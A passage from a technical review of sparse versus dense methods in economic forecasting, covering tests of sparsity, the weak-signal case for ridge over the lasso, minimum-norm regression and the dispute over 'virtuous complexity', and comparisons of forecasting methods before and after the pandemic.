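For violent crime and murder, centring alone could change the sign of the estimate. In the second application, on Black workers' move into semi-skilled jobs after the Second World War, the estimate ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, depending on the baseline categories and which redundant columns were dropped. The original estimate was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.17. The third application, on moral values and voting for Donald Trump, was less sensitive, and changing the baseline categories moved the estimates by a third to a half of a standard error.

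### Two tests of sparsity

Kolesár and colleagues also developed two tests of sparsity for cases with fewer controls than observations. The first is a Hausman test, which compares the sparse and least-squares estimates of the treatment effect. If the sparsity assumption holds, both estimates are centred on the true effect, and the sparse estimate is more precise. The variance of the difference between them should then be roughly the least-squares variance minus the sparse variance. A difference too large to be explained by this variance is evidence against sparsity. Reporting both estimates therefore checks the robustness of the sparse estimate, not of least squares, as some researchers assume.

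The second test re-estimates the lasso's coefficients by least squares, then compares the sum of squared errors with that from least squares on all the controls. Including all the controls always fits the sample better, but if the equation is sparse, the improvement should be no more than overfitting would produce. With 294 useless controls, 576 observations and independent noise of variance v, the sum of squared errors would fall by 294v on average. The test estimates this expected fall from the lasso's errors. The gap between the actual fall and the estimate has a standard deviation of about 17v, so the test rejects sparsity at the 5% level if the fall exceeds the estimate by more than about 28v.

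A researcher can apply this residual test to the outcome equation or to the equation that predicts the treatment from the controls. Double selection relies on sparsity in both equations. The table gives the p-values, in per cent, for the original coding of the controls. A value below 5 rejects sparsity at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Hausman test | Residual test, outcome equation | Residual test, treatment equation |
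|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Property crime | 82.6 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| Murder | 21.0 | 43.3 | 0.4 |
| Share of Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Trump vote relative to earlier Republican candidates | 6.1 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Trump vote in 2016 | 94.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Trump vote in the primaries | 15.5 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

At least one test rejects sparsity for six of the seven outcomes. For five of them, Kolesár and colleagues could not find a coding that passed all three tests. In simulations where sparsity was true, the tests rejected it in at most about 6% of cases, so false rejections are unlikely to explain the results. Running three tests for each outcome raises the chance that at least one rejects by luck, but many of the p-values are far below 5%.

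A sparse model may still forecast well when sparsity is rejected for causal estimates. When k and T grow together, valid inference on one treatment effect requires s to be small relative to √k/ln k, whereas accurate prediction only requires s to be small relative to k/ln k. With 294 controls, these benchmarks are about 3 and 52, ignoring constants. An equation with ten important controls could therefore be sparse enough for forecasting but too dense for double selection.

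Kolesár and colleagues give two further reasons why recoding matters less for prediction. Forecasters care about average accuracy over many cases, which may hold steady even when individual forecasts change. They can also check their methods on test data, whereas nobody observes the true causal effect.

Their advice to use least squares unless k is close to T also applies only to causal estimates. With 130 controls and 659 observations, sparsity could reduce the standard error of a treatment effect by about 10% under standard assumptions. In a forecasting equation of the same size, least squares would add 0.25v to the mean squared error, because the forecast depends on all 130 coefficients.

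### Murder rates under both approaches

Giannone and colleagues found the murder data sparse, while Kolesár and colleagues reject sparsity in an application built on the same data, but these findings concern different equations. Giannone and colleagues predicted the change in murder rates, always including the abortion rate and year effects as predictors. The test of that outcome equation does not reject sparsity (p-value 43.3%). Kolesár and colleagues reject sparsity in the equation that predicts the abortion rate from the controls, an equation that Giannone and colleagues did not study.

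The data also differ slightly. Giannone and colleagues' 284 controls and 12 year effects add up to 296 columns. Kolesár and colleagues found the same number in the original study's control matrix, where a coding error had left three redundant columns. Their corrected matrix has 294 columns, none redundant. A difference this small is unlikely to explain a change from sparse to dense.

The centring of the controls may matter more. With some choices of centring, murder passes all three tests, and the p-value for the treatment equation rises as high as 26%. Income squared, the one control that stood out in Giannone and colleagues' results, also depends on centring. If they had centred income at a different point before squaring it, the same relationship would have required both income and its square. That equation would still be sparse, but recentring the variables behind many squares and interactions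 could spread the effects over more controls.

However, failing to reject sparsity is not strong evidence for it. In the simple case with independent noise, the residual test has an even chance of rejecting only when the controls that the lasso leaves out contribute a variance of about 0.11v. With five true predictors, approximate sparsity with a constant of one allows only 0.009v. The outcome equation for murder could therefore be moderately dense without failing the test.

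It may also contain very little signal of any kind. Least squares with all the controls leaves about 56% of the variance of the murder outcome unexplained in the sample, more than the 49% that would be expected with 294 useless controls. It leaves 30% unexplained for violent crime and 33% for property crime, which suggests that the controls have more predictive power there. In Giannone and colleagues' simulations, the estimate of q clustered near zero whenever the predictors jointly explained very little, even if all of them mattered. The one clearly sparse result among the six datasets could therefore reflect weak signals. In *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, Shen and Xiu (2025) also propose weak signals as a reason for the lasso's poor results on economic data.

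## Weak signals: can lasso's failures reveal a dense world?

Shen and Xiu argue that ridge forecasting better than the lasso does not establish that many predictors matter, although economists often draw that conclusion. The lasso also forecasts worse than ridge when only some predictors matter but each has an effect too small to detect, so a sparse equation can produce the same ranking of methods as a dense one.

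Small effects are common in economics. Shen and Xiu collected more than 20,000 R-squared values from articles published in 2022 in eight leading economics and finance journals. A quarter of the values were below 9.7% in economics and below 5.8% in finance. Journals tend to publish stronger results, so typical values are probably lower. One reason signals are weak in financial data, according to a Chicago Booth article about the research, is that sophisticated investors have already exploited the opportunities that were easy to find.

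### When the zero forecast is hard to beat

Let τ be the sum of the squared true coefficients, and let the noise variance be 1. If the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, τ is also the variance of y that they explain. Shen and Xiu prove that the zero forecast is asymptotically optimal when T and k grow together and τ shrinks towards zero more slowly than T^(−1/3). Even a forecaster who knew the distribution from which the coefficients came could reduce the part of the error not due to noise by at most a vanishing percentage.

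Their conditions also imply that a typical relevant coefficient is small compared with its standard error. This requires the number of relevant predictors, s, to grow faster than k^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and constants. For 130 predictors, k^(2/3) is about 26. The main theorems therefore allow most coefficients to be zero but do not cover an equation with only a handful of relevant predictors.

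In this setting, the zero forecast, ridge and the lasso have nearly the same error if the forecaster chooses the penalties well. To separate them, Shen and Xiu subtract the zero forecast's squared error from each method's and multiply the difference by k/(Tτ²). A negative result means the method beats the zero forecast.

### Why ridge can use weak signals and the lasso cannot

With uncorrelated predictors and a heavy penalty, ridge gives each predictor roughly a small multiple m of the coefficient from regressing y on that predictor alone. Compared with the zero forecast, this changes the expected squared error by about

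m²k/T − 2mτ

The first term is the noise in k estimated coefficients, and the second is the benefit from the signal. Halving m halves the benefit but cuts the noise to a quarter, so a small enough m always beats the zero forecast. Setting m = Tτ/(kL) and applying Shen and Xiu's scaling gives

1/L² − 2/L

which is their limit for ridge when all the other constants equal 1. L is the ridge penalty on a suitable scale.

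| Scaled penalty L | Ridge's scaled error relative to the zero forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.75 |
| 10 | −0.19 |

A penalty that is too light does far more damage than one that is too heavy. The best unscaled penalty is inversely proportional to τ, which the forecaster does not know, but Shen and Xiu prove that cross-validation still finds this penalty in large samples if the observations are independent.

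Ridge's gain is small in absolute terms. With uncorrelated predictors, its out-of-sample R-squared is about T/k times the square of the true R-squared. If k equals T and the predictors truly explain 5% of the variance, ridge gets only about 0.25%. A tiny out-of-sample R-squared can therefore understate how much information the predictors contain.

The lasso cannot scale every coefficient down in this way. It removes noise by raising a threshold, which also removes signal. Suppose 300 uncorrelated predictors have equal coefficients and together explain 5% of the variance in 500 observations. Each true coefficient then equals only 0.3 standard errors. At a threshold of two standard errors, most predictors that pass do so by luck, and keeping them adds more noise than signal. The lasso starts to beat the zero forecast on average only at a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors. At that threshold,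 no predictor passes in about 80% of samples, and the average gain is less than a thousandth of ridge's.

Shen and Xiu prove the general result that, under their conditions, the lasso's scaled error is non-negative at every penalty, with probability approaching one. Missing a relevant predictor doesn't make the lasso less accurate than the zero forecast, which ignores all predictors. The lasso loses accuracy by including useless predictors, and only a penalty heavy enough to remove every predictor excludes them.

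They also consider the case where only one of k = T uncorrelated predictors is relevant. If its coefficient is no more than √(ln T)/10 standard errors (about 0.25 with 659 months), the lasso again almost never beats the zero forecast. Ridge beats it at some penalty with probability of at least one half. This guarantee is modest because the proof relies on the half of samples in which noise happens to push the estimate in the right direction, and a forecaster cannot tell whether a given sample is one of them.

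### How sparse, and how weak?

Shen and Xiu's simulations show when the ranking changes. For each case, they generated 1,000 datasets of 500 observations on 300 predictors and chose the penalties by ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives the median scaled errors. Its third column, calculated from their settings, shows the typical size of a relevant coefficient.

| Relevant predictors, on average | True R-squared | Coefficient, in standard errors | Ridge | Lasso |
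|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 5% | 0.3 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 60 | 5% | 0.7 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 15 | 5% | 1.3 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| 6 | 5% | 2.1 | −0.23 | −2.05 |
| 6 | 2% | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 50% | 2.9 | −0.30 | −0.41 |

The scaling depends on the true R-squared, so errors are comparable only between rows with the same R-squared. At an R-squared of 5%, one unit of scaled error is 0.0046 times the noise variance.

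The second row supports the main argument because ridge wins even though four-fifths of the coefficients are zero. Ridge's result is almost the same as when four-fifths of them matter. In 36% of these samples the lasso did no better or worse than the zero forecast, and in a quarter of them its scaled error was above 0.52. When the same 60 predictors explain half of the variance, the lasso wins.

However, in the fourth row, where only six predictors are relevant, the lasso does much better than ridge even though the true R-squared is still 5%, because each coefficient is large enough to stand out. Shen and Xiu emphasise that this advantage disappears when the R-squared is 2%. Whether a signal is too weak for the lasso therefore depends on the size of the individual coefficients as well as the total R-squared. If the lasso loses to ridge, the equation could be dense, or it could be sparse with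 small coefficients. It is less likely to have only a few nonzero coefficients, all of two standard errors or more.

Shen and Xiu found a similar pattern among non-linear methods when they compared two ways of combining decision trees, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data. With 60 of the 300 predictors relevant and an R-squared of 5%, random forests, which average many separately grown trees, used all 300 and usually beat the zero forecast. Boosted trees, which build each new tree on the errors of the earlier ones, used about 28 predictors on average and struggled to beat it.

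### Subset selection under heavy noise

Best subset selection suffers even more from noise, because it does not shrink the coefficients it keeps. Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017) give an extreme example in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*. If no predictor matters but the forecaster still keeps m of them, the set that fits the sample best is the one that fits the most noise. Best subset selection picks that set, so its prediction error, measured at the sample's own predictor values, is the largest of any set of m predictors.

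Among 130 useless, uncorrelated candidates, the best-fitting one has a squared t-statistic of about 8 on average. Using it adds about 8v/T to the squared forecast error, compared with v/T for a candidate picked at random.

Mazumder and colleagues also simulated 40 observations on 60 predictors, of which only five mattered. Best subset selection was most accurate when there was little noise. When the signal had half the variance of the noise, ridge appeared to forecast best, even though the true equation was sparse. The results average only ten datasets, but they illustrate the point Shen and Xiu made years later.

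Their remedy is to keep the limit on the number of predictors and add a ridge or lasso penalty to the coefficients. In the noisy simulations, this roughly matched the better of ridge and the lasso while using fewer predictors than the lasso. A forecaster who needs a short equation can therefore have one with less overfitting than ordinary subset selection produces.

Standard theory does not predict that ridge will win in such cases, because under its usual worst-case comparison the lasso and best subset selection are optimal for sparse equations at any signal-to-noise ratio. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) suggests a possible reason: the comparison considers only the coefficients that are hardest to estimate, so it cannot show how the ranking changes with signal strength. The lasso can also leave avoidable error in sparse problems. In *Prediction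 Suboptimality of the Lasso in Sparse Linear Regression* (2026), a ridge refinement of the lasso estimates reduced prediction loss in all 1,000 simulated datasets, at every penalty and in both designs tested.

### Back to the six datasets

Shen and Xiu then compared ridge and the lasso on data similar to Giannone and colleagues' six datasets, with some series updated and a larger set of stock-return predictors. The table gives out-of-sample R-squared values in per cent, relative to a benchmark that ignores the candidate predictors.

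| Variable to predict | Benchmark | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equity premium | Past average | 0.80 | −12.19 |
| Individual stock returns | Zero | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Economic growth | Constant | 6.58 | −14.58 |
| Change in murder rates | Abortion rate and year effects | 0.48 | −1.01 |
| Court rulings | Constant | 26.27 | 20.37 |
| Court rulings | Constant and two measures of caseload | 1.89 | −3.43 |
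| Industrial production | Constant | 15.29 | 15.40 |
| Industrial production | Autoregression | 3.49 | 3.69 |

The murder data are the most interesting case because they were the only data for which Giannone and colleagues' method clearly favoured a sparse equation, yet ridge still forecast better than the lasso. Shen and Xiu take this as a sign that the controls are weak, and argue that the data do not show whether the true equation is sparse or dense. Ridge's R-squared averaged 0.48% over 104 overlapping splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points, so its lead over the benchmark is too small to prove much on its own.

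Weak signals cannot fully explain the lasso's worst results. With weak signals, a perfectly tuned lasso would match the zero forecast, with an R-squared of about zero. For the equity premium, the lasso's R-squared of −12.19% means cross-validation chose penalties that were much too light, which is unsurprising when the first estimation sample has only 17 annual observations. For economic growth, a few of the 100 random splits produced most of the loss. Without those extreme values, the lasso's average R-squared was −0.56%.

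Lasso did not fail on industrial production. Both methods reduced the squared error by about 15% relative to a constant, so these predictors contain strong signals. Much of that gain disappeared when the benchmark was an autoregression, but the two methods still performed almost equally. The weak-signal argument is therefore stronger for the financial and microeconomic datasets than for the macroeconomic series that most of the forecasting literature uses.

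### Strong factors break the assumptions

Macroeconomic series also violate one of the theory's main assumptions. Shen and Xiu require every eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix to stay below a fixed limit as k grows, but a factor common to most of the series produces an eigenvalue that grows with k. In the earlier one-factor example, with 100 standardised predictors and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the largest eigenvalue is 50.5. With 1,000 predictors, it is 500.5.

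Without that limit, small coefficients don't imply a weak signal. In the one-factor example, the squares of the 100 best coefficients sum to only 0.0098, yet together the predictors explain almost half of the variance of y. If the predictors were uncorrelated, coefficients that small would explain about 1% of the variance.

Shen and Xiu allow a benchmark equation with a few strong, observed predictors, such as past values of y, and prove that ridge on the remaining weak predictors improves on it. The proof assumes that the strong predictors are known, so it does not cover a forecaster who first removes common factors, which must be estimated.

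### Fitting the past perfectly

The same assumption explains a direct conflict over minimum-norm least squares. This method, also called ridgeless regression, applies when k exceeds T. Of all the sets of coefficients that fit the past exactly, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares:

X′(XX′)⁻¹y

Ridgeless regression is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty falls to zero. In some settings it forecasts well despite fitting all the noise in the sample, which is called benign overfitting. Liao and colleagues prove that it can forecast as accurately as a regression on the true factors, while Shen and Xiu prove that it forecasts less accurately than simply predicting zero.

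The next table compares the two settings for 100 observations. In both, the predictable part of y and the noise each have variance 1, so the zero forecast adds 1 to the squared error. In the second column the predictors are uncorrelated, and in the third they follow the one-factor example. The figures come from standard formulas and approximations for Gaussian data.

| Predictors | Error added, uncorrelated predictors | Error added, one common factor |
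|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 1.03 |
| 500 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The error is huge when k is just above T, because fitting every observation then requires very large coefficients. As k grows, the method can fit the same noise with many tiny coefficients, which hardly affect the forecast for a new month, so the error falls again. This second fall, after the peak at k = T, is known as double descent.

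When the predictors are uncorrelated, both the signal and the noise disappear as more predictors are added. The method captures only T/k of the signal and adds noise of T/(k − T − 1), so it beats the zero forecast only if the predictors explain more than half of the variance of y. When the predictors share a common factor, each added predictor is another measurement of that factor, so the noise averages out and the signal remains.

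Liao and colleagues allow for weaker factors and for many predictors unrelated to those factors, but they require k to be much larger than T without growing too fast relative to the factors' strength. They also assume that the idiosyncratic components do not help to predict y and are independent over time, which is doubtful for monthly series.

Adding lags of y does not have the same effect. Liao and colleagues prove that, with 100 observations and no constant, an autoregression with 90 lags gives exactly the same minimum-norm forecast as one with 10. Each extra lag removes an observation from the estimation sample, so it does not raise the eigenvalues of X′X as a new predictor does.

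### Adding random numbers to the predictors

If too few predictors are available, Liao and colleagues recommend adding columns of random numbers. They compute the minimum-norm coefficients, forecast using only the coefficients on the real predictors, and average the forecasts over repeated draws of the random columns.

Adding random columns to X is closely related to ridge. With N random columns of variance one, the matrix XX′ gains a random component whose average is N times the identity matrix, and ridge with λ = N adds exactly that average. Adding random columns is slightly less biased for the same N, but in the simulations its squared error was only about 1% below that of cross-validated ridge when the factors were equally strong, and about 3% below when they were mixed.

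The two papers therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Shen and Xiu reject minimum-norm least squares because it shrinks too little when signals are weak. Adding random columns increases the shrinkage, so with enough of them the method should beat the zero forecast in their setting too. Both papers also find that the method forecasts economic growth poorly without random columns. With 45 countries for estimation and about 60 predictors, Shen and Xiu report an out-of-sample R-squared of −837%, and Liao and colleagues report very large errors. Adding 336 random columns reduced the mean squared error to 0.94, compared with 1.19 for ridge and 1.26 for the lasso.

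For the annual equity premium, Liao and colleagues added 985 random columns to 15 real predictors and obtained an out-of-sample R-squared of 1.81%, compared with −11.92% for ridge and −14.49% for the lasso. Adding the columns acts roughly like ridge with λ = 985, which with 20 years of data would shrink the coefficients of uncorrelated predictors to about 2% of their least-squares values, so their forecast must stay close to the historical average.

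The poor ridge result contrasts with Shen and Xiu's 0.80% for almost the same predictors. Liao and colleagues used 20-year rolling windows and five-fold cross-validation, while Shen and Xiu used an expanding window. Liao and colleagues also chose the number of random columns on data from before 1960, and a fixed heavy ridge penalty chosen on the same data might have done about as well. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the random columns from that of choosing the amount of shrinkage more reliably.

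### The dispute over very large return models

The boldest claims for models with more parameters than observations concern the stock market. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) prove that, in their setting, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and report that larger models performed better in US data. According to the working-paper version, the R-squared and the Sharpe ratio generally rise with the number of parameters, even with minimal shrinkage. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that return.

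In their most striking test, they turned 15 variables into 12,000 predictors, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the original variables. They estimated the coefficients by minimum-norm least squares on only 12 months of data, then used each forecast to decide how much to invest in the market the following month.

Good investment results need not contradict Shen and Xiu's theorem, which is about squared errors. When k is far above T and the predictors are uncorrelated, the minimum-norm forecast is nearly proportional to a heavily shrunk ridge forecast, but larger. Making forecasts ten times too large greatly increases their squared error, but multiplying every position by the same factor doesn't change an investor's Sharpe ratio.

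In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) accepts that the strategy made money but disputes that it learned anything from the predictors. When there are more predictors than observations, the minimum-norm forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the estimation window, with weights that depend on how similar each past month's predictor values are to the current ones. With 12,000 random features, and before a further standardisation step, the similarity between two months falls approximately as exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between their original variables.

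Most of the 15 variables, such as the dividend-price ratio, change slowly, so the months in a 12-month window that are most similar to the current one are usually the latest. The forecast therefore gives recent returns the most weight, which produces a momentum strategy that invests more after the market has risen. When the variables are volatile, all the past months are less similar to the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy invests less. Both effects follow from how the predictors behave and would occur even if returns had no momentum.

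Nagel built a simple strategy on this basis. It gives the past 12 monthly returns linearly declining weights and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. Its abnormal return, the part not explained by market exposure, had a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the 12,000-predictor strategy. Controlling for the simple strategy removed about two-thirds of the 12,000-predictor strategy's abnormal return and left a t-statistic of 0.9. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

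He also ran two experiments to test whether the large model learned from the data. In the first, he altered the returns so that they tended to reverse instead of continuing. The model still gave recent returns positive weights and lost money relative to the market benchmark. In the second, he removed most of the predictors' information about returns but preserved their persistence and changing volatility. The abnormal returns stayed almost the same. These experiments are stronger evidence that the model did not learn from the data than the similar performance of the simple strategy, because a model that had learned a real relationship should have responded to both changes.

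Other critics focus on how Malamud and colleagues measured performance. Buncic (2025), cited by Nagel, found that the advantage of larger models disappears if one averages the forecasts over the random weights before measuring their performance. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models effectively creates a large one. This dispute matters less for the 12,000-predictor model, whose forecasts barely change from one set of random weights to another.

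Nagel found the same momentum pattern with windows of 60 and 120 months. His basic result, that the forecast is a similarity-weighted average of past outcomes, holds for any minimum-norm regression with more predictors than observations, so it also applies to Liao and colleagues' equity-premium regressions before they average over the random columns. Repeating their forecasts on altered returns would help show whether the gains come from the economic predictors or from the same kind of mechanical weighting.

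## What forecasting comparisons show

Forecasting comparisons consistently show that an equation with many predictors needs some restriction on its coefficients, but which restriction works best depends on the variable being forecast, the horizon and the years tested. Many of the differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from luck.

### Shrinkage and non-linearity

Chi and colleagues forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate from 130 series. They predicted quantiles instead of the average. The 95% quantile is the level that the change should stay below 95% of the time, so it measures the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. When this forecast is scored, an outcome above it counts 19 times as much as an outcome equally far below it. For the median, both errors count equally.

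Their models ranged from a linear equation to neural networks with two hidden layers, all with a ridge-type penalty. They used forecasts for 1980 to 1999 to choose the type of network and the amount of shrinkage, and kept these choices fixed for the test, which began in 2000. The next table, calculated from their results, gives the change in average loss relative to a forecast that ignores all the predictors. The shrunk versions use the amount of shrinkage that did best before 2000.

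| Quantile | Linear, shrunk | Network, shrunk | Linear, no shrinkage | Network, no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −7% | 0% | +73% | +82% |
| 50% | −7% | −5% | +13% | +50% |
| 95% | −28% | −17% | +28% | +30% |

Without shrinkage, every model did worse than using no predictors. With shrinkage, the linear equation did at least as well as the network, although the search for the best network could also select a linear one. The gain was largest for the risk of rising unemployment, where it was about 2.2 times its standard error, compared with about 1.6 times for the median.

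Chi and colleagues did not test the lasso or a factor model, so their results support shrinkage but not any particular kind. Their benchmark also leaves out past unemployment, which makes it easier to beat than an autoregression, as Shen and Xiu's results for industrial production showed.

The finding that non-linearity adds little conflicts with two earlier studies. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe and co-authors tested the features of machine learning separately. They concluded that non-linearity helped most and that the standard factor model remained the best way to restrict a large set of predictors. Medeiros and colleagues found in 2021 that random forests forecast US inflation better than the lasso, ridge and factor models.

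### Before and after the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *LGB+*, compared about ten methods on six quarterly US variables, one, two and four quarters ahead. The predictors came from FRED-QD, the quarterly counterpart of FRED-MD. The methods included:

- a factor model with four principal components, each entered with two lags, and four past values of the target;
- ridge regression on the full set of predictors, including their lags, their moving averages and the principal components;
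- random forests;
- TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial datasets, which reads the estimation sample and produces a forecast without further training;
- the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs.

The first test period ran from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The second began in 2021 for inflation, housing starts and the term spread (the gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury yields), and in 2022 for the other variables. It ended in early 2025. The benchmark was an autoregression with four lags. Each cell in the next table gives the root mean squared error relative to this benchmark, before and then after the pandemic. The last row gives the median over all variables and horizons, calculated from the paper's results.

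| Target, one quarter ahead | Factor model | Ridge | Random forest | TabPFN | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.00, 1.49 | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.93, 1.06 | 0.90, 1.02 | 0.90, 1.20 |
| Unemployment | 0.89, 1.94 | 1.04, 1.14 | 0.86, 1.43 | 0.84, 0.86 | 1.07, 1.15 |
| Inflation | 1.19, 1.43 | 1.05, 1.44 | 0.96, 1.18 | 1.02, 1.16 | 0.86, 1.59 |
| Industrial production | 0.99, 2.56 | 1.12, 0.96 | 1.01, 1.06 | 1.12, 1.37 | 1.21, 0.89 |
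| Housing starts | 1.43, 2.42 | 1.08, 0.89 | 1.02, 0.91 | 1.03, 1.11 | 1.02, 0.84 |
| Term spread | 1.23, 1.73 | 1.02, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.98 | 1.05, 0.82 | not available |
| Median, all horizons | 1.17, 1.87 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.96, 1.13 | 0.99, 1.07 | 0.94, 0.99 |

Ridge was more accurate than the factor model in 31 of the 36 combinations of variable, horizon and period. It was also the steadiest of the statistical methods in the table, with almost the same median in both periods. But its lead over the autoregression was small. It beat the autoregression in 22 of the 36 cases, and only one of those differences was statistically significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. The factor model beat the autoregression in four cases, never significantly, and was significantly worse in seven.

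The method that forecast best before the pandemic was also the best afterwards in only three of the 18 combinations of variable and horizon, counting one tie. For inflation, random forests beat both ridge and the factor model at every horizon before 2020, in line with what Medeiros and colleagues had found. After the pandemic, the random forests' errors were 16% to 22% larger than the autoregression's.

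The professional forecasters' ranking also changed. Their inflation forecasts were the most accurate at every horizon before 2020, but afterwards their one-quarter inflation forecasts were 59% worse than the autoregression's. On industrial production, they mostly trailed the autoregression before 2020 but beat it at every horizon afterwards. Goulet Coulombe notes that they alone did not predict a recession after interest rates rose in 2022.

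Goulet Coulombe did not include the lasso. The closest method in the comparison is the paper's own, LGB+. At each step, the algorithm computes two small corrections to the forecast, a shallow decision tree and a linear term in the single predictor most correlated with the remaining errors. It keeps whichever does better on observations held out of that step. Repeating only the linear correction would approximately trace out the lasso's solutions, from heavy penalties to light ones. For unemployment one quarter ahead, LGB+ had a ratio of 0.67 before the pandemic, the best of any method, and 1.39 afterwards. Most of the pre-pandemic gain came from the linear terms.

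### Stock and Watson's test of 143 series

The factor model's weak results in 2026 contrast with those in Stock and Watson's *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012). They tested whether principal components beyond the first five improve forecasts, using 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008. They forecast each series in turn over 1985 to 2008, estimating the equation on the previous 100 quarters.

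The benchmark was least squares on the first five components. The other methods could use 50 components, and each multiplied a component's least-squares coefficient by a number that depended on its t-statistic. Pre-testing, or hard selection, multiplies by one or zero. Bagging averages the pre-test over many resampled datasets, so the multiplier changes gradually with the t-statistic. With a threshold of 1.96, pre-testing drops a coefficient with a t-statistic of 1 and leaves one with a t-statistic of 3 unchanged, while bagging multiplies them by 0.42 and 0.93.

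The table summarises root mean squared errors relative to the five-component model, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the 143 series.

| Method | Median, one quarter ahead | Range | Median, four quarters ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.007 | 0.92–1.14 | 0.980 | 0.88–1.11 |
| Least squares, 50 components | 1.110 | 0.97–1.28 | 1.066 | 0.94–1.19 |
| Pre-testing | 1.048 | 0.97–1.14 | 1.048 | 0.93–1.13 |
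| Bagging | 1.022 | 0.94–1.10 | 1.016 | 0.92–1.09 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 0.92–1.10 | 1.014 | 0.90–1.09 |

For a typical series, the extra components did not help, regardless of how the forecaster shrank their coefficients. Gradual shrinkage did less harm than pre-testing, and both did less harm than no shrinkage. The exceptions included inventories and new orders, for which Bayesian model averaging had a median ratio of 0.92 one quarter ahead.

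But the five-component model had only modest success against the autoregression, beating it for 85 of the 143 series one quarter ahead and 53 of them four quarters ahead. It did best on unemployment, where the autoregression's median error was 14% larger one quarter ahead.

The equations that produced these similar errors were very different. When Stock and Watson estimated the shrinkage on the full sample, model averaging put at least 90% of its weight on the first five components for about a quarter of the series, but only about 5% for another quarter.

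The two studies tested different methods, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Stock and Watson shrank the coefficients on principal components, while Goulet Coulombe ran ridge on a much larger set of lags and moving averages as well as the components. Goulet Coulombe's 2026 factor model also included lags of each component and was re-estimated only every two years. Estimating the eight extra coefficients explains little of that model's poor record. By the least-squares formula for Gaussian predictors, with the 184 quarters available at the start, they would raise the root mean squared error by only about 2% over the autoregression's, compared with a median loss of 17%. Changing relationships, or extreme values of the components during the financial crisis, could account for more.

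### Sparse and dense priors that take turns

Gruber and Kastner compared sparse and dense methods in vector autoregressions, which forecast several variables from the past values of all of them. They used quarterly US data similar to Stock and Watson's and changed only the prior on the coefficients. The Minnesota prior, which dates from the 1980s, was at the dense end of the range. It shrinks coefficients on other variables more than those on a variable's own past, and coefficients on distant lags more than those on recent ones.

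Global-local priors were at the sparse end. They set a common level of shrinkage for all the coefficients but let each one depart from it, so that most end up near zero while a few stay large. To check the ordering, Gruber and Kastner drew coefficients from each prior and measured how unequal their sizes were, on a scale from zero (all the same size) to one (only one is non-zero). The order was nearly the same after the priors were updated with the data, so the sparsity of the estimates partly reflected the prior, as Fava and Lopes had also found.

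In simulations, the global-local priors estimated the coefficients most accurately when the true coefficients were sparse, and the Minnesota priors did best when they were fully dense. On the US data, global-local priors that allow different levels of shrinkage for a variable's own past and for other variables had the highest overall predictive score, but the best prior changed with the variable and the period.

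A forecaster can therefore let the data move weight from one prior to another. Gruber and Kastner did this with dynamic model averaging, which Raftery and colleagues introduced in 2010. It has two steps each period:

1. Raise each model's current weight to a power a slightly below one, then rescale the weights to sum to one. This pulls them towards equality. Use them to average the forecasts.
2. When the outcome arrives, multiply each weight by the probability density that the model had given to that outcome, and rescale again.

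Suppose a sparse and a dense model start with equal weights and the forgetting factor a is 0.95. If the sparse model gives each outcome twice the density that the dense model does for four quarters, its weight rises to 93%. If the dense model then gives each outcome twice the density that the sparse model does for four quarters, the sparse model's weight falls to 38%. Under ordinary Bayesian averaging, where a is 1, it would fall only to 50%, because old and new quarters would count equally.

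Dynamic model averaging shifts weight to a model only after that model has started to do better, so it helps most when good and bad spells last several quarters. A lower forgetting factor, a, makes the weights adjust faster but also makes them more sensitive to luck.

### Shrinking first, then removing

Forecasters can also apply shrinkage first and then sparsity. Huber, Koop and Onorante (2019) did this in *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models*, using models whose coefficients can drift over time. They estimated each model with a global-local prior, which leaves many coefficients small but none exactly zero, and then applied a simple rule to every posterior draw to make the coefficients sparse.

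For a standardised predictor with T observations, the rule sets a coefficient b to zero if its absolute value is no more than T^(−1/3). Otherwise it shrinks b towards zero by 1/(Tb²). With 200 observations, the cut-off is 0.17, so a coefficient of 0.15 becomes zero, 0.2 becomes 0.075 and 0.3 becomes 0.24. Larger coefficients shrink less. Because each draw may drop different predictors, the final forecast averages over many sparse equations, much as Bayesian model averaging does.

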